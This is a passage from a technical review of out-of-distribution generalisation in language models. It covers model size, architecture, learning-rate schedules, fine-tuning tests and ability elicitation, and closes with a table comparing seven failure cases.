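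Both results apply to models at or very near the lowest possible loss. In practice, larger models usually have a lower loss than smaller ones, and the proofs don't rule out that this improvement helps on unfamiliar inputs. The results also require test inputs that have little or no probability in training. The rule-breaking strings meet this condition, but it is less clear that books do for a model trained on the web, where some pages resemble books. The proofs also show only that a bad model with a low loss exists, not that training would find it.

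The main reply is that optimisation and architecture favour some solutions over others. Reizinger and colleagues accept this and attribute the 43.7% to such preferences, known as inductive biases, because following the rule did not lower the loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) provides further evidence. Among models with almost identical pretraining loss, larger models and later checkpoints did better on subsequent tasks, and ordinary training gave better results than training designed to find a bad solution. More parameters or steps can therefore help even after the loss has stopped falling.

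Mayilvahanan and colleagues, by contrast, found that model size made almost no difference once models had the same training data and the same loss. The findings are compatible if size matters mainly near the minimum loss, where the 2022 study found the differences. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied models that were still improving. They also measured loss on ordinary text and on the answers to benchmark questions, where the training data may have left less room for different solutions.

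Architecture can also matter at equal loss. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on strings that start with b and contain an even number of a's, then tested them on prompts that started with a. A transformer, a Mamba model and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, all had test losses between 0.274 and 0.277. The LSTM kept the number of a's even in 86% of cases, Mamba in 59% and the transformer in 45%. Guessing would give 50%. On languages with more complex structure, such as nested brackets, the transformer did best. The unfamiliar prompts don't explain all of the difference between the networks, because the transformer also broke the rule on most familiar prompts.

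The transformer's results had a standard deviation of 46 points across five seeds, which is close to the maximum possible. Repeating a run with new seeds can reveal this kind of spread. If the runs have the same ID score but very different OOD scores, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT models did, the data and objective don't determine the solution. If the runs agree, the data and objective may still not determine it, because the architecture may lead every run to the same wrong rule, as with BERT and the unbroken-run shortcut.

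Researchers can then add training examples on which the competing solutions give different answers, or change the objective. A different objective can also alter the effect of model size. Li and colleagues found that larger generative classifiers did better on both familiar and unfamiliar online comments and satellite images, whereas ordinary classifiers gained little from extra parameters. But on tissue images from a new hospital, a small generative classifier did significantly better than one 5.5 times as large. The researchers suspect that the larger one overfitted the limited training data.

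### Changing the architecture

If a different architecture closes the gap with the same data, the data must have contained enough information. Looped transformers closed the gap this way for chaining facts. Their success supports Wang and colleagues' diagnosis that the facts were in the wrong layers, but an ordinary transformer can also chain those facts if suitable training examples are added.

Testing a larger model is not enough to test the architecture, because size can increase in several ways. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares direct answers with written reasoning on logic problems. The models were trained on problems that needed up to 6 steps of deduction and tested on problems that needed up to 12. Adding attention heads didn't close the gap between direct and written answers within the training time, and the models needed more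 layers. An experiment that only widened the model would have found a plateau, even though adding layers could remove it.

If several architectures have the same gap, the data are a more likely cause than the architectures. Chang and colleagues measured a data requirement that grew at the same rate for Mamba as for GPT-2. This evidence is indirect, because two architectures can share a weakness. Using settings chosen for an old architecture can also easily put a new one at a disadvantage.

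### Restarting the learning-rate schedule

In a long training run, the gap may stop shrinking because the updates have become very small. Many developers use a cosine schedule. After a short warm-up, the learning rate at step t of a run of T steps is

η(t) = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

where η_max is the highest rate and η_min the lowest, typically a tenth of the highest. In a run of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's, the rate would be 29% of its peak at step 100,000 and 10% at the end. A gap that becomes flat only that late is weaker evidence of a limit than one that levels off at step 20,000, as in the copying test.

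Continuing a run to see whether the gap shrinks further can mislead. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) explains that the final learning rate is generally too low for much further progress, and that raising it again makes the loss jump and recover only slowly. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage* (2025), a run resumed after its cosine schedule has ended does worse than one planned at the full length. But *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when the continued run uses new data, the learning rate has to be raised again for the model to adapt well.

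A better test uses a constant learning rate followed by a short cooldown, in which the rate falls to zero. Researchers can save a checkpoint before the cooldown, run the cooldown on one copy, and keep training another at the full rate. In the 2024 study of training durations, models with 210 million parameters did about as well with this schedule as with a cosine schedule. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps matched the cosine schedule almost perfectly.

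To test whether the learning-rate schedule caused a plateau, researchers could take copies of the model from steps 20,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000, train each one further while lowering the learning rate, and then measure the gap. If the gap kept shrinking from one copy to the next, the schedule probably caused the original plateau. If the gap stayed flat, that would rule out the schedule as the cause over this range and strengthen the case for a limit on how far longer training can shrink the gap, but only for the same model and kind of data.

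Changing the learning-rate schedule may not make much difference for text from a different source, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same relationship between losses with a cosine schedule as with a constant rate and cooldown.

### Fine-tuning on a few unfamiliar examples

Fine-tuning a model on a few OOD examples can show how much it is missing. A few hundred were enough to fix most of the failures in Clymer and colleagues' reward models, though the models may have learned something new from the examples. Researchers can check this by using the same examples to fine-tune a model that lacks the relevant pretraining. If that model also succeeds, it learned the skill from the examples.

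Researchers could make the test more informative for rare tokens by fine-tuning a model to copy half of them and then testing it on the other half. If only the first half improved, the model probably had trouble copying rare tokens because each token's own vectors had too little training. If both halves improved, the model had probably become better at copying in general, or more inclined to do it. Niu and colleagues didn't run this test.

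Failure after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers placed a small transformer inside a larger one so that both gave exactly the same outputs. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on a later task differed by 10%. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore learn differently from the same examples, so a failure may reflect how a model stores what it knows.

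### Drawing out an ability

A test can also understate what a model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds an example in MUSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. Among models with only pretraining, the larger ones had no clear advantage, but after further training, larger models did clearly better. The paper suggests that larger models can have more potential even when their initial scores are similar. Larger models may instead have learned more from the later training.

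Flat results across models from different developers are especially hard to interpret. *Caliper* (2026) measured how much accuracy on causal-reasoning questions depends on their wording. This gap didn't close between 14 billion and 671 billion parameters, and was between 5.0 and 9.8 points in models from 2025 and 2026. But these models differed in their data and later training as well as their size. The effect was reversed in one 405-billion-parameter version of Llama that another company had tuned. The paper attributes this to an interaction between the tuning and the yes-or-no format of the questions, rather than to better reasoning.

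Trying a second way of adapting a model can show whether the first caused its failures. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models an artificial language and then tested them on five others that were increasingly different from it. On the original language, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt. On the other five, the two methods gave similar results, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. So the failures were probably not specific to one method, though a third might have done better.

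Letting a model write out intermediate steps tests whether it has an ability that its immediate answers don't show. If the gap closes, the model has the necessary knowledge and can do each operation, but couldn't complete them all before giving an immediate answer. That may still be a limit of the architecture, and it matters in settings where the model can't write out its steps.

If the gap stops shrinking, the model may never have learned to write useful steps, as with the models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned on parity. The training data may also be insufficient. Chang and colleagues found that when one token affected the answer by two routes, written steps reduced the data a model needed. But the steps didn't fully solve the problem unless training included nearly every combination.

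### The seven cases compared

The evidence is strongest for chaining facts, because the layer analysis and the experiments that changed the architecture and the data all support the same explanation. For rare tokens, the plateau is well documented but its cause is not, since nobody has run a controlled experiment to remove it from a model trained on web text. The entries below on what helped include partial improvements, and the diagnoses apply to the experiments described rather than to every language model.

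| Case | Effect of size | Effect of more training | What narrowed or closed the gap | Best-supported diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rare tokens | Similar gap from 410 million to 12 billion parameters | Narrows until about step 20,000, then stays flat | Resetting token vectors, on an artificial task only | Barely trained tokens (tentative) |
| Text from another source | Roughly constant loss difference for English text; shrinking for the largest molecule collections | None beyond its effect on familiar loss | Training on the other source or on more suitable data | Training data that don't cover the other source |
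| New combinations of known parts | Little with most fine-tuning; smaller relative gap with prompt tuning or examples in the prompt | Not separated from the effect of more data | More varied combinations in training; other ways of adapting the model | Missing combinations, and fine-tuning that favours common patterns |
| Chaining two facts | None in ordinary transformers | None in 2 million steps | Shared or looped layers; training chains that use the facts | Facts missing from the layers that need them |
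| Longer problems | Little for direct answers; large for addition with written steps | More short examples help if the model writes its steps | Full written steps; suitable position codes; splitting the task | Procedures tied to trained lengths, and errors that build up |
| Shortcuts | No consistent benefit on tests that expose them | Can replace a shortcut or make a good solution fade | Data that make the shortcut fail or harder to learn; a different objective | Several rules that fit the training data |
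| Rewritten and unpublished problems | Unknown, because other factors changed too | Unknown for pretraining alone | Reasoning training, more computation per question and better harnesses, perhaps also similar training problems | A mixture of misapplied methods, harder problems and ability that the test didn't draw out |
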